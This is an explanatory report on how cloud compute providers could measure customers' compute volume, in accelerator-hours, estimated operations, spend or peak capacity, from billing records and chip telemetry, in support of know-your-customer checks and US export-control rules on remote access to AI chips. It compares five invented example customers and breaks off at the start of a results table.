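# Measuring a cloud customer's compute volume from billing records and telemetry

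## Why a provider would measure a customer's compute

A compute provider is a company that rents out computing hardware, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google. "Compute" means computing power, and a customer's compute volume is the amount it rents over some period. Providers already measure this volume because they charge for it. Several proposals would also make legal duties depend on how much compute a provider supplies to a customer, and one US export rule has done so since November 2026. The choice of unit matters for these duties because a customer can look large when the provider counts chips and much smaller when it counts the arithmetic those chips perform.

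### What the customer rents

In infrastructure as a service, the provider owns and maintains machines in a data center, and the customer runs its own software on them over the internet. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archived copy of a US proposal from January 2024, defines the service broadly. The definition covers virtual machines, which divide one physical computer among several customers, and "bare-metal" servers, which one customer has to itself. It also covers free trials and services in which the provider handles part of the configuration. The customer must be able to install software of its own choosing, so a person who types questions into a chatbot is not renting infrastructure in this sense, even though the chatbot runs on a cloud company's hardware.

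For AI, the important part of the machine is the accelerator, a chip built for parallel arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is a common example, and its B200 is newer and faster. Google makes its own accelerator, the TPU. A large job runs on thousands of accelerators at once, and a fast network links them into a cluster.

An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI models consist largely of big tables of numbers that are multiplied together during training and use, so the count of operations is a natural measure of how much computing a job took. Operations on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, are usually abbreviated as FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Every chip has a theoretical peak, the most operations per second it could perform in a given number format (shorter, less precise formats let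 it go faster). Real jobs fall below that peak. Utilization is the number of operations a job usefully performs divided by the number the chip could perform at its theoretical peak in the same time.

Customers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's numerical parameters by running enormous quantities of data through it. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces many answers.

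### The case for checks that depend on volume

Banks have to identify their clients and those clients' owners, and they look harder at clients who seem risky. Regulators call this know-your-customer, or KYC. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for something similar in AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) then set out such a scheme for cloud companies, with a threshold that a provider could work out from its own billing records.

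Measuring a customer's compute was meant to address two concerns. The first was a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips through a cloud account, and no US rule required the provider to identify the customer. The second was public safety. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, might one day help non-experts make biological weapons or carry out automated cyberattacks. Training such a model takes far more compute than ordinary cloud use, and few developers can afford to build their own data centers, so a list of the largest cloud customers would nearly match a list of frontier developers.

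Renting out compute also gives the provider control that a chip seller lacks. A cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip or see what its new owner does with it.

A provider would tie its checks to compute volume to avoid the cost of investigating every customer. Such costs can be large. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers and a full investigation only for those above a high volume threshold. A due diligence tier is a band of compute volume in which all customers get the same depth of identity and purpose checks.

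Compute volume is an imperfect guide to danger, as Egan and Heim concede. In 2023, some specialized models that needed little compute already raised concerns about biochemical weapons and cyberattacks, and a volume threshold misses them. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops catching the models it was meant to catch, and someone has to keep updating it. Both points are strong objections to any claim that small customers are safe. They are weaker objections to a volume tier, which assumes only that it is worth identifying the few customers able to train frontier models.

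### A threshold in total operations

Under the scheme, the government would set the threshold as a total number of operations. Egan and Heim gave no figure but suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have reached it, and their developers could bear the burden, since an estimate from the period put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry. It might lower the threshold if training methods became more efficient, or raise it if defenses against misuse improved.

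The provider already logs the type of chip and the number of chip-hours because it bills by the hour, and it can convert those hours into operations without seeing the customer's code or data. It keeps a running total for each customer, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that approaches the threshold goes through the full checks and loses access if it reaches the threshold without completing them.

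Those checks follow the banking model. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least a quarter of it. It would verify these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute is for, and watch for use that does not fit the answer. If a customer matched a profile the government had marked as high-risk, the provider would report it.

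A provider learns a customer's total compute only as the customer uses it, so a training run may be nearly over before the total is known. Egan and Heim answer that nobody acquires thousands of scarce accelerators on impulse, and that orders worth tens of millions of dollars go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. They also expect most customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it.

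If few customers are near the threshold, as the second expectation holds, a unit that is wrong by a factor of two will still put nearly every customer in the right tier, so the provider may as well use the easiest unit. If many are near it, the errors will determine who gets investigated. Egan and Heim support the expectation without customer data, arguing that AI projects differ in size by orders of magnitude, that the big ones cost a great deal, and that few companies attempt them. The argument is reasonable for training. But their scheme leaves out inference, while a total built from chip-hours counts an hour of inference the same as an hour of training. They also acknowledge that providers cannot always tell which one a customer is doing. A company that serves a popular model all year could therefore cross a threshold that the government set for training.

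Even a customer that only trains models uses more compute than its final training run requires, because it runs experiments first. Egan and Heim put the total at two to four times the compute of the final run. A threshold set at the compute of a final training run will therefore also flag some developers of considerably smaller models.

### What became of it in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has since taken up customer identification and, separately, the counting of compute.

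The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a proposed rule of January 29, 2024, carried out two executive orders. The older order, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent US servers, attack from them and move to new ones before anybody learns who they are. Under the proposal, US providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account, regardless of compute volume, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The Bureau likened this to the know-your-customer duties of other industries.

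The newer order, from October 2023, added a reporting duty for large AI models. A provider that knew of a transaction which could result in a foreign customer training a model useful for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it. Under the text in AGORA, the report must include the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, and the model of accelerator. The duty could also begin during training. In one of the rule's worked examples, a training job is outside the definition at first but meets it once adjustments during training give the company reason to expect a more capable model.

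The proposal asked for a count of operations for a single training run, as one item in a report that the provider would already have to file. It did not ask anyone to add up all the compute a customer rents, and it left later rules to set the size at which a model would qualify. Its definition of a floating-point operation was also loose, since it included any "assignment" of a floating-point number. Read literally, that would count copying a number as well as multiplying it.

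The Commerce Department had not put the proposal into force by March 2025, when AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed but not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the October 2023 order, which had created the duty to report training runs.

Attention then moved to data centers abroad. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on license applications to export certain advanced chips. Applicants must show that the recipient screens its remote users, and must list any who are based in China, Russia and several other countries or who belong to companies headquartered there.

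The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes further by setting a compute threshold. It requires a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips when the sender knows that they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the export-control score for chips, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The stated aim, in the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.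 ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, under an executive order.)

This rule took effect on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency takes comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already supplied such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The threshold may still change, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

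The November rule applies only to customers from particular places, and it counts the capacity of the chips. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have covered all customers and counted the operations that the chips perform over time.

### Four units and four tests

A provider could measure a customer's compute in accelerator-hours, estimated operations, spend or peak concurrent capacity. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator that the provider allocates to a customer for one hour, whether or not the chip does any work. Estimated operations are the provider's estimate of how many additions and multiplications the customer's chips performed. Spend is what the customer pays for compute. Peak concurrent capacity is the most accelerator performance the customer holds at one time. The first three measures add up over time, but a customer who keeps a cluster for a day has the same peak capacity as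 one who keeps it for a year.

The right measure of compute for sorting customers into tiers depends on what the tiers are for. If regulators want to find frontier training runs, the measure should rise with the amount of training a customer does. If they want to limit the compute available to an embargoed company, the measure should also include idle chips, because the company could start using them at any time.

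The provider must also be able to calculate the unit from its billing records, which log the product, quantity, time, price and account, and its telemetry, the automatic measurements of how the hardware is running. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data, so a unit that required looking inside the job would not work for customers who use it.

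Each of these units is partly an estimate, which is tolerable if the size and direction of the error are known. If a figure is always too high, but by no more than a known factor, a regulator can set its threshold to account for that. A figure that might be too high for one customer and too low for the next is much less useful.

The last test is whether the customer can easily change the result. Banks in the United States have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and people who wanted to avoid the report began breaking their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect the same with compute, where a customer could divide a large project into pieces that each stay under the threshold or spread it over several accounts. Developers prefer one large, well-connected cluster to scattered machines, so splitting up a training run has a disadvantage,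 and a unit passes if that disadvantage is large enough to deter most customers.

### Five customers

The table lists five invented customers for comparing the units. They all rent from the same provider over the same 365-day year, and they rent nothing from it beyond what the table shows.

| Customer | Accelerators at this provider | Period | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16,000 H100s | 60 days | Trains a model |
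| B | 2,000 H100s | All year | Serves a finished model to users |
| C | 4,000 H100s | All year | Reserves the chips, but uses them only a third of the time |
| D | 7,000 B200s | 60 days | Trains a model |
| E | 8,000 H100s | 60 days | Does the same work as A, with the other half of it elsewhere |

Customer A is the sort of customer Egan and Heim had in mind, with one large training run in one place. B does no training, but its much smaller cluster runs continuously. C pays for a lot of compute that it leaves idle, so the amount it rents differs from the amount it uses. D has fewer but faster chips than A, so the two are hard to compare until the provider decides how many H100s a B200 counts as. E is carrying out the same project as A, but this provider bills it for half as many chips.

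## What billing records and telemetry show

A provider's data on a customer ranges from a contract for thousands of chips to counters inside each chip, which monitoring software can read several times a second. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes this data in detail. It draws on the privacy policies and other public documents of large and small providers, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Lambda, and on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

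They also point out that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of data exist but cannot check how a provider calculates the hours on a bill, for example whether it charges for time lost to a broken server.

The finer layers of data let a provider estimate more closely how many operations a customer's chips performed, but fewer providers collect them by default, and customers have more ways to distort them.

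### Contracts and bills

When a customer reserves machines for days or months, the reservation gives the type of machine, the number and the dates, so the provider knows before any work starts how much the customer could compute. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget and calculate it by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the reserved time and an assumed utilization. The result is an estimate, which is too low if the customer's software is more efficient than the provider assumed. Leaving out the assumed utilization gives an upper limit.

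The compute budget covers everything the customer runs. Customer A's contract for 16,000 H100s over 60 days would allow one large training run or hundreds of small ones, and the provider cannot tell from the contract which to expect. The US export rule of November 2026 counts the capacity of the chips, so the distinction doesn't matter for that rule.

A customer can also rent machines on demand, and the provider charges in units that range from a second to an hour. The bill lists which machines the customer had and for how long. The provider converts machines to accelerators by looking up how many chips each type of machine contains. Customers with reservations pay for idle time too, so C's bill shows 4,000 H100s all year even though C uses them only a third of the time.

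Heim and colleagues judge that billing data, which every provider keeps, would be very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Customers can more easily falsify their identity, because much of the identity information providers collect, such as names, billing addresses and IP addresses, comes from them or their devices. A large customer that opens four accounts under different names will get four accurate bills and look to the provider like four medium-sized customers.

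The provider could also misreport. Some AI developers are part of the company that runs the data center, and others have close financial ties to it, as OpenAI had with Microsoft when Heim and colleagues wrote. In these cases, both sides profit from fast progress and have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend extra outside scrutiny.

### Networks and power

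The provider built the network, so it knows which of a customer's servers can exchange data fast enough to share a large job. Where the servers are doesn't change the measured volume, but it helps the provider judge how much of that volume could belong to one job. A single training run would be plausible if A's 16,000 chips were in one cluster, but much less so if they were spread over ten data centers.

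Providers also monitor traffic between servers to keep their clusters healthy. The amount, timing, source and destination of this traffic can show which servers are working together. They meter traffic into and out of the cluster too, and sometimes charge for it. Heavy, regular traffic between E's servers and machines elsewhere would suggest that E is using other chips for the same job. The number of operations can't be calculated from traffic alone, because two jobs can send the same amount of data and do very different amounts of arithmetic.

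Power readings are a better guide to whether chips are working. A server draws far more power when it runs a job than when it is idle, so a provider could see from power alone that C's chips are idle most of the time. The provider could not easily convert the power into operations, because power does not rise in proportion to performance and moving data also uses energy. Heim and colleagues suggest that calibrating the readings for each device could improve the estimate.

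Operators already have reasons to log power for each chip. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the company's fleet-monitoring software collects from enrolled machines. It recommends one power reading as the authoritative source for "policy and billing" and a running total of energy for identifying the customers who use the most power over time.

A customer who wanted to mislead the provider could change a job so that its traffic or power use looked different. Heim and colleagues expect this would usually slow the job down. The delay would be expensive on thousands of rented accelerators, but a customer with a strong reason to hide might accept the cost.

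### Readings from the chip

The best-known accelerator metric is "GPU utilization", which operators use to plan capacity. NVIDIA's documentation page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were executing. Each sample covers between a sixth of a second and one second. The metric does not measure how much of the chip a kernel uses. On NVIDIA's A100, an older accelerator with 108 processing cores, a small kernel that kept one core busy and left the other 107 idle would produce a GPU utilization of 100%.

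So the figure can be close to 100% even when the chips are performing less than 1% of the operations they could at their theoretical peak. For most purposes of measuring volume, it shows only whether a customer has left the chips completely idle.

NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for part of its data center monitoring software, describes more detailed counters. One of them, core activity, is the share of time a core had work assigned to it, averaged over all cores on the chip. For the small program in the example, it would be just under 1%. NVIDIA considers a value below 50% a likely sign of ineffective use.

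A high value is harder to interpret because a core waiting for data from memory counts as active. Customer B's chips, which answer users' requests, could have high core activity and still do fairly little arithmetic. NVIDIA therefore treats a value of 80% or more as necessary but not sufficient for effective use.

Averaging over the cores also hides how the customer used them. Core activity is 20% whether a program occupies every core for a fifth of the time or a fifth of the cores all the time. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to speed up the program, but not to a provider measuring volume, because the core time is the same.

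The tensor activity counter comes closest to measuring AI work. It records the share of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores, which multiply large tables of numbers, were active. Other counters cover the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, separately for 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so a provider cannot convert activity into a count of operations without knowing which format the job used.

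Even then the conversion is inexact. In an example from NVIDIA's documentation, a test program multiplies tables of 16-bit numbers on an A100 as fast as it can. Tensor activity settles at about 93%, and the program measures its speed at about 253 trillion operations per second. The A100's theoretical peak in that format is 312 trillion, so a provider that multiplied the peak by 93% would get 290 trillion, about 15% too many. This is probably because the chip was running below its top clock speed. The counter measures the share of cycles, so it doesn't fall when the clock slows. NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software also logs the clock speed, so a provider could correct for this.

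Heim and colleagues suggest that traffic to and from the chip's memory could also help a provider estimate operations. But relying on memory traffic alone is risky, because in the same test the memory reading stayed at zero while the tensor cores ran almost without a break. The test is artificial, and a real AI model is too large to avoid main memory in this way. Even so, the amount of arithmetic per byte moved varies from job to job, and the provider doesn't know the ratio for a job it cannot inspect.

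Providers can collect these readings, but they do so less routinely than they collect billing data. The providers Heim and colleagues interviewed said they often collect this kind of data to understand customers' jobs and improve their services. In summarizing what providers hold, however, Heim and colleagues write only that some collect readings at the level of individual servers and chips. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

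There are technical obstacles too. NVIDIA's counters require administrator rights on the machine. Some chips cannot record all the counters at once, so the software switches between groups of them and estimates the rest by sampling. NVIDIA's developer tools also compete for the same counters, and the company advises pausing monitoring while a developer uses those tools. The monitoring software then records blanks, and a provider would have to decide whether to treat these as idle time, full use or something in between.

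*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to read detailed activity data from Nvidia chips. The chip adds up the activity continuously, so the software does not miss short bursts between readings. The researchers observed no conflict with the developer tools. Readings must be at least a tenth of a second apart, which makes no difference to a provider that wants a monthly total.

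One reading per second from each of A's chips would come to about 83 billion readings per counter over 60 days. The readings are averages over time, so the provider could keep the data manageable by combining them into one figure per chip per hour without changing the total. It would then match each chip's serial number to the customer who had the chip during that hour.

### Code, data and confidential computing

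The most detailed layer is the customer's own code, data and training settings. A provider could use these to work out what a job was for and how many operations it required, but providers do not collect them. They normally look at customer data only with permission, when they must to keep the cluster running, or when legally compelled.

Without the customer's code, a provider cannot tell useful operations from wasted ones. If a training run crashes and the customer repeats the last six hours, the chip counters count those operations twice. Heim and colleagues therefore describe even measured operations as an upper bound on what went into a particular job.

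Confidential computing uses a technical barrier to stop the provider from looking at a customer's data, instead of relying on the provider's promise not to look. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but data is normally readable in memory while a program uses it. Some processors can create a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the provider cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and data center processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

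Confidential computing has no effect on billing records, because the customer still rents a known number of chips for a known number of hours. It also doesn't hide the server's power use or the amount of data that crosses the provider's network. Chip counters are a less dependable source. Heim and colleagues caution that some chip-level readings could expose details of a customer's data, and a customer who pays for confidentiality might want the provider to turn them off.

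The same technology could eventually give a provider better information, because the protected area can produce a verifiable statement about a job, such as how much compute it used, without the customer revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reported that nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models.

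### How the service changes the view

Which layers a provider can read depends largely on who runs the software on the machine.

| Service | What the customer controls | What the provider can see of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal server | The operating system and all software | Servers, hours, power and network traffic |
| Virtual machine | The software inside the virtual machine | The same, and sometimes chip readings |
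| Managed training | The training code and data | Individual jobs, usually with chip readings |
| Model access priced per token | The text or other input it sends | Tokens processed and the model used |

Reading Nvidia's counters requires administrator rights, which the customer has on a bare-metal server. The provider can read the counters only if the customer agrees to run monitoring software, and the customer could switch that software off. Power and network readings do not depend on the customer's cooperation in the same way.

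In a virtual machine, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can take some measurements from there. The provider may also split one accelerator among several customers. Nvidia's chips can be split into up to seven parts, and Nvidia's monitoring software can report readings for each part, so the provider can still attribute the activity to the right customer. Counting each part as a whole accelerator would overstate the volume up to sevenfold.

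In managed training, the customer submits a job and the provider runs the machines. The provider therefore knows when each job starts and ends and has its own administrator rights, so it can measure a training run more directly than in either kind of server rental.

A customer who pays per token has no accelerators. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the provider processes tokens from many customers on the same chips. The provider could divide its total chip time among customers in proportion to their tokens, but the result would depend on how it did the division. If the company selling the tokens rents its chips from a cloud provider, as customer B might, the cloud provider sees only B, not the people who use B's model.

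The legal definitions do not follow these differences in visibility. BSA (2024), a software industry trade group, asked the US government to explicitly exclude ready-made software and managed platforms from its proposed customer checks, arguing that the risk of misuse is low when customers use predefined software. If that exclusion covered managed training, it would exempt the service in which the provider can see a training run most clearly. Heim and colleagues would include a managed platform if it gave customers enough freedom to run their own large-scale work, but they leave out access to ready-made models.

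### The dispute over monitoring

The January 2024 proposal, which would have made US providers report certain training runs by foreign customers, drew 522 submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Several trade groups objected that providers would have to report things they could not see.

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and therefore cannot know when a customer is training an AI model. It said they also lack the specialists to judge whether the model meets a technical definition, and it asked the government to let providers rely on customers' own statements.

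The Computer & Communications Industry Association and ten other associations made a milder claim in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024). They argued that the rule would not work in practice because providers do not "readily" have information on customers' training practices or cybersecurity. They added that foreign customers, particularly in Europe, might lose trust in US providers if they believed the companies were collecting personal information to pass to law enforcement.

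Some large providers also filed their own comments. Amazon Web Services warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers, Friedman reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). Microsoft wanted the government to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman's *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (2024).

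In a March 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues argue, as Egan and Heim do, that a provider can estimate a customer's compute without reading any code or data. They also think providers can probably recognize large training runs from patterns in the hardware readings, which is harder than measuring volume.

The trade groups' statements do not refute the claim about volume. The proposal would have required providers to report much more than volume, including customers' training practices and cybersecurity, and whether a model could assist cyberattacks. The groups have a good case that providers cannot see most of this, but a company that bills by the hour knows how many hours it sold. The i2Coalition's claim that providers have no means to monitor workloads is also hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which commercial providers described collecting telemetry. That claim may well hold for smaller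 hosting companies that have never needed detailed data on accelerators.

BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, came close to accepting a measure of volume. It recommended that the government replace the proposal's vague definition of a large AI model with a compute threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It conceded, as Egan and Heim had, that a threshold misses powerful small models. It added that a threshold would catch some customers who were not training models, because it believed providers cannot tell what a customer uses the compute for. BSA still preferred a threshold because it considered it more objective than the proposal's definition.

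Another objection is legal, and it applies even to data the provider already has. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, generally forbids providers to give customer records to the government without legal process. BSA explains that the government needs a subpoena for basic details such as a name and address, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. It argues that the government would need at least a court order to get the estimated number of operations in a training run. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, raised the same conflict and added that a store of sensitive customer information would attract attackers.

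This objection applies strongly to automatic reports to the government, but much less to a provider that counts a customer's compute internally to decide how thoroughly to check that customer, because the provider discloses nothing. The provider should still explain this to its customers. Heim and colleagues say that the terms of service should state clearly how the company collects, stores and uses hardware readings.

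BSA suggested limiting the reports to the amount of compute and having foreign customers file them directly with the government. The provider would only confirm that a customer had filed, but it would still have to measure customers' compute to know which ones were supposed to file.

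## Accelerator-hours

The simplest way for a provider to measure a customer's compute is to count the accelerator-hours it has sold to that customer. It multiplies the number of accelerators allocated to the customer by the hours the customer had them. If the number changed during the period, the provider adds up the hours for each accelerator instead. Customer A had 16,000 H100s for 60 days, which is 16,000 × 60 × 24, or about 23.0 million accelerator-hours.

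An accelerator is allocated to a customer for as long as the provider keeps it available exclusively to that customer. "GPU-hours" can also mean the hours a customer reserved, the hours on its bill, or the hours in which the chips were working. For customer C, the working hours are a third of the other figures.

### Four kinds of hours

Reserved hours are those a customer books in advance, billed hours are those the provider charges for, and used hours are those in which the accelerator is running the customer's programs.

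An example in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* shows how reserved and used hours can differ from allocated hours. A customer reserves one machine for five hours, doesn't start it until the second hour, and keeps it running for an hour after the reservation ends. The customer has reserved five hours, but AWS has allocated and billed six. The customer has used at most five, because the machine may have been idle for some of the time it was on.

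Billed hours are usually close to allocated hours. AWS charges for reservations by the second, with a minimum of one minute, so rounding hardly affects the total for a customer with millions of hours. But billed hours can be too low when the provider allocates chips without charging for them, as in a free trial. A company that trains models in its own data centers may also not bill itself for the hours it uses. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover this internal supply too, so that an AI company cannot avoid the rules by classifying its use as internal. For these users, the provider would have to count hours from its allocation logs.

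### How the form of purchase matters

A customer that rents on demand has no reserved capacity and pays for each machine only until returning it, so its allocated and billed hours are the same. It therefore has a reason to return machines it no longer needs.

If a customer reserves capacity for 20 machines and runs 15, AWS bills it for 15 running machines and five unused ones. AWS's detailed usage report has one line for the total reserved, one for the running machines and one for the idle ones. Adding all three would give 40 machines instead of 20. The report also gives the fee for canceling a future reservation the same usage code as idle capacity, and only a separate status column distinguishes them. A query that ignores that column could count hours on machines the customer never had.

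The idle hours can also be billed to another account. AWS's *Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2024) explains that an organization whose accounts share a reservation can choose which account pays for the unused part. C's 11.7 million used hours could appear in one account and its 23.4 million idle hours in another, so the provider has to total the hours for the whole organization.

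AWS also sells "Reserved Instances", which are mainly a discount for committing to a fixed term. According to AWS's *Reserved Instances billing*, the customer pays for the whole term regardless of use. AWS notes elsewhere that reserving capacity is optional. A customer who doesn't reserve capacity and runs nothing pays for hours in which it has no machine, so its billed hours exceed its allocated hours.

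Providers should assign prepaid accelerator-hours by the start and end dates of the reserved block, not by invoice date. AWS, for example, sells blocks of accelerators for a fixed future period and, according to its *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, charges the full price when the customer books. Using the invoice date could put a January training run in the previous year.

Interruptible capacity is cheaper because the provider can take it back when a higher-paying customer needs it. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in a cluster of 155,410 accelerators that Alibaba's departments share. High-priority jobs alone occupied 68% of the cluster's capacity, and interruptible jobs raised occupancy to 93%. Some of the extra capacity came from departments that temporarily released chips they had reserved for busier times. During those hours,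 one department's reservation and another's allocation covered the same chip. A provider that counted both would report more hours than its chips had. Counting only allocated hours avoids this by crediting each hour only to the customer who could use the chip at the time.

### How many allocated hours are idle

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez et al., 2026) recorded the activity of 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. It counted a GPU that had a program loaded as idle if its computing and memory activity stayed below 5%, and its data traffic below 1 GB per second, for at least five seconds. In jobs of two hours or more, the GPUs were active for 61% of the allocated time. For another 24%, no program was loaded, often because a job was still downloading a model or preparing data. For the remaining 15%, a program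 was loaded but the GPU was idle.

Allocated hours in this cluster were therefore about 1.6 times the active hours. Training jobs were idle for only 13% of the time after a program was loaded. If the same share applied to customer A, about 3 million of its 23.0 million hours would be idle. The real figure could well be lower, since a company that pays for 16,000 H100s has more reason to keep them busy than a university researcher does.

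The number of used hours also depends on what counts as use. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, studied 7,399 jobs on a university cluster in the fall of 2024. Only 2.8% of the reserved GPU time went to jobs that left their GPUs idle from start to finish, but half of the single-GPU jobs had an average core activity below 5%. Counting every hour in which a chip did anything would therefore give a much higher total than scaling each hour by the chip's activity, though scaling is a step toward estimating operations.

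Commercial clusters have idle chips too. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, analyzed 40 million records from the Alibaba cluster. In 52.7% of them, a job received a place on a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run, for example because its software had not finished loading. This percentage counts jobs, and the median job asked for only one GPU and about 25 minutes, so it does not mean that half of the hours were wasted. Among training jobs, which tend to be larger, about 92% became ready.

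Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud clusters, reports much lower GPU utilization than the academic studies do. Utilization averaged 5% across the clusters it analyzed on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, in data through April 2026. The company profits from showing that its customers waste capacity, and ordinary business clusters are a poor guide to the ones frontier developers use for training.

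Used hours can never exceed allocated hours, so a provider that counts allocated hours may overestimate use, but it does not know by how much. The ratio of allocated to used hours is three to one for customer C and could be close to one for customer A, so a regulator could not correct for idle time by dividing every customer's hours by the same number.

### What counts as one accelerator

Nvidia's B200 is a single package containing two dies, or separate pieces of silicon. Counting packages gives customer D 7,000 accelerators and 10.1 million hours, while counting dies would double both figures. Cloud price lists usually count packages. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a rack, which the customer rents as one unit, as 72 B200s at $10.58 an hour each. A regulator would still have to specify which to count, because otherwise two providers could report the same cluster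 differently.

Google and Amazon also rent out chips of their own design. Google numbers some of its TPU machines by cores and others by chips, so a "v4-8" has eight cores on four chips, while a "v6e-8" has eight chips. Amazon rents its Trainium chips by the machine, such as a server with 16 chips. A provider can convert these units into chip counts with a lookup table, but an hour on one company's chip is not the same amount of computing as an hour on another's.

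When a customer rents only part of a chip, the natural rule is to count the fraction, so a quarter of a GPU for four hours is one accelerator-hour. Fractions rarely matter for large customers, because large models need all of a chip's memory and programs that share a chip tend to slow each other down. In the Alibaba records, 11.4% of jobs requested less than one GPU, but Li and colleagues found that these requests made up a negligible share of the GPUs.

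### Services that charge per token

A customer who pays per token has zero accelerator-hours by definition. If customer B stopped renting 2,000 H100s and instead paid the provider per token to host its model, its total would fall from 17.5 million hours to zero, although the provider's chips would be doing much the same work.

A provider could divide accelerator-hours among customers by the number of tokens each one bought. If 1,000 accelerators served a model for a day, a customer who bought 40% of the tokens would get 9,600 of the 24,000 hours. But the accelerators may have been idle for half the day, because services keep spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns. Leaving out the idle hours would reduce the customer's total to 4,800. Dividing by tokens would also assign too many hours to a customer who mostly sends long documents and gets short answers, because an accelerator takes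 longer to generate a token than to read one.

Idle capacity can be a large part of the total. In the Alibaba cluster, jobs that answered live requests had a median core activity of only 6%. An estimate of hours per token therefore depends heavily on who the idle capacity is attributed to, and the bill doesn't contain the information needed to decide that.

A regulator looking for frontier training runs can reasonably count zero accelerator-hours for a customer who only buys tokens from a finished model, because that customer cannot use the chips running the model to train a new one. Zero is harder to defend in export control, because the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its November 2026 rule to limit computing power that could be used to run advanced models as well as to train them.

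### Resold hours

Cloud companies also rent from each other. Suppose customer B rented its H100s from a smaller cloud company, which rented them from the provider. The provider would attribute 17.5 million hours to the smaller company, and the smaller company would attribute the same hours to B. If a regulator added the two reports, it would count 35.0 million hours, twice the real number.

The regulator could avoid counting resold hours twice by having each company report them separately and including only hours sold to a final user in the total. This requires the provider to know which of its customers are resellers. Otherwise, a reseller with hundreds of small customers will look like one very large customer and go through checks meant for a frontier developer. A large customer could also split its purchases among ten resellers, and the provider would see ten companies of moderate size.

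An accelerator-hour counts toward the customer who has access to the compute, regardless of who owns the hardware. In guidance on the since-repealed AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognized that one company may own a data center, another may own the chips inside it, and a third may have access to the compute. The November 2026 rule also depends on access, since it covers data centers that provide compute to the listed companies "directly or indirectly". A data center that sells through a reseller therefore has to ask who the reseller's customers are.

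### The five customers in accelerator-hours

| Customer | Calculation | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
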